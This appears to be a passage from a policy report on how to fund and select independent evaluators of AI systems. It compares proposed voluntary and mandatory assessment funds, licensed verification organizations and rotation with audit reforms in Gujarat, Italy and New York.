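Few employers have published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Employers without a published report may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

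Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

These studies counted published reports and did not recalculate the ratios, so they provide little evidence about whether the auditors were biased. They do show that defining independence achieves little when employers can decide whether they need an audit.

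### Proposals for AI

The proposals for AI mostly separate the company's money from its choice of evaluator. The table compares two of them with the reforms in Gujarat and Italy.

| Arrangement | Chooses the auditor | Provides the money | Checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Research funds | Engineering colleges, by remeasuring |
| Italy after 2012 | Interior Ministry, at random | Municipality | National Court of Auditors, from the auditor's documents |
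| Voluntary fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | The fund | AI companies and charities | Accreditation bodies, in the long run |
| Mandatory fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | A committee of the fund | AI companies, by law | A separate oversight body |

#### A voluntary fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies contribute to a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. The fund would select and pay the assessors.

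If AI companies paid into a shared fund that chose and paid the assessors, a company could not reward or punish a particular assessor through its fee. But a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing. If five companies each paid $20 million and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, so its managers would have a reason to keep every company satisfied.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, shows that a trust can reduce this problem but not remove it. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, which holds the contracts with board members. Meta can't take the money back, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

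#### A mandatory fund and licensed evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose making payment compulsory in their November 2026 paper on independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that would assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. Each finding would apply to a particular version and use of a system, so a favorable report on a tutoring program would not cover the same model when it screens job applicants.

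Under this plan, an oversight body would decide which organizations qualify as IVOs and review their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect fees from AI companies and pay the IVOs. For each evaluation, qualified IVOs would submit a plan and a price, and an allocation committee would compare prices only among those that met the technical requirements. The company could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement.

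The IVO would receive its fee in stages, for instance when it finished collecting data and when it delivered its report. It would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures. Paying more for more failures would give it the same incentive to exaggerate that finders have in a bounty program.

US drug regulation is a precedent. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products, and they can't take a rejected drug to a rival regulator. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which collects mandatory fees from public companies. That precedent is weaker because the fees pay for oversight of auditors, while the companies still choose and pay the auditors.

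Two of the paper's authors work at Humane Intelligence, which could gain from a law that required more outside evaluations. The fund's managers could also come under pressure from politicians or the companies that supply all its money. Under the plan, a public body would therefore approve the fund's budget and fees, and an outside auditor would examine its accounts every year.

#### Rotation

Rotation limits how long an evaluator and a company can work together. Koivula and Tlaie propose replacing assessors after a set period, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotation as one way to share work among qualified IVOs. Rotation alone does not change who picks the evaluator, and if the company still does, a reputation for leniency can still help evaluators win work. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not prevent widespread false reports.

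#### What the new laws do

Several US states passed laws on outside AI evaluation in 2026. California will let organizations apply for status as independent verification organizations (IVOs), but it does not require AI companies to use IVOs. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five IVOs. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo annual audits by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by federally licensed IVOs.

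Licensing lets a public agency decide which auditors are qualified, but it does not by itself stop a developer from picking the most lenient of them. Much will depend on how Illinois defines financial independence, since an auditor could own no shares in a developer and still rely on the fees that developer pays.

### How far the evidence transfers

In Gujarat, a second reading could show that the first was wrong, because both teams measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology. Evaluators have no agreed instrument for measuring whether an AI system is safe enough to release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify the ways a system might fail. The most advanced AI systems have general abilities and work in open-ended settings, and experts have not agreed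 on how best to model their risks.

Rechecks are less effective when the second evaluator is also unreliable. Suppose 30 of 100 AI models have a serious problem. A careful evaluator judges each model as well as current methods allow, while a lazy one passes them all without checking them. A second careful evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, then rechecks every model.

| Accuracy of current methods | Rechecks that agree with the careful evaluator | Rechecks that agree with the lazy evaluator |
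|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 90 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| 70% | 58 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

Rechecks can identify the lazy evaluator when the methods are accurate, but not when they are only 70% accurate. In that case, a bonus like Gujarat's would reward both evaluators equally.

Some parts of an AI evaluation can be checked by repeating them, much like a pollution reading. A second team can rerun a fixed set of test items on the same version of a model, regrade a sample of responses, or inspect the logs to confirm that the evaluator ran the tests it reported. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their proposed fund for replication and retesting that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Such checks can establish that an evaluator did the work, but not that its overall judgment of the risk was right.

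Italy's experience is encouraging because its auditors, like AI evaluators, had to use judgment that nobody could easily recheck, and taking the choice of auditor away from mayors still seems to have helped. But researchers could see the improvement because a town's debts and tax receipts appear in its accounts every year. It would be much harder to tell whether better evaluations had prevented a rare AI disaster.

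Random assignment also needs enough qualified people. Gujarat's experiment drew on a market of 42 audit firms in its first year, and Italy has more than 150,000 registered accountants. Experienced AI evaluators are much scarcer. If only three organizations are qualified, a random draw gives a company the same evaluator again a third of the time, and all three can expect to evaluate that company again soon. Kalkar and colleagues also worry about the social and professional ties between evaluators and AI company staff, which a fund would not change.

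A fund can assign an evaluator but can't make an AI company open its records. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want an arbitrator who can make binding decisions in disputes about access. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not get a good result by withholding information.

Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the plants that faced those penalties were the ones that cut their pollution. Honest reports made little difference to plants only slightly over the limit, which faced less risk of them. An AI developer may also ignore an unfavorable evaluation unless a regulator, insurer or large customer is prepared to act on it.
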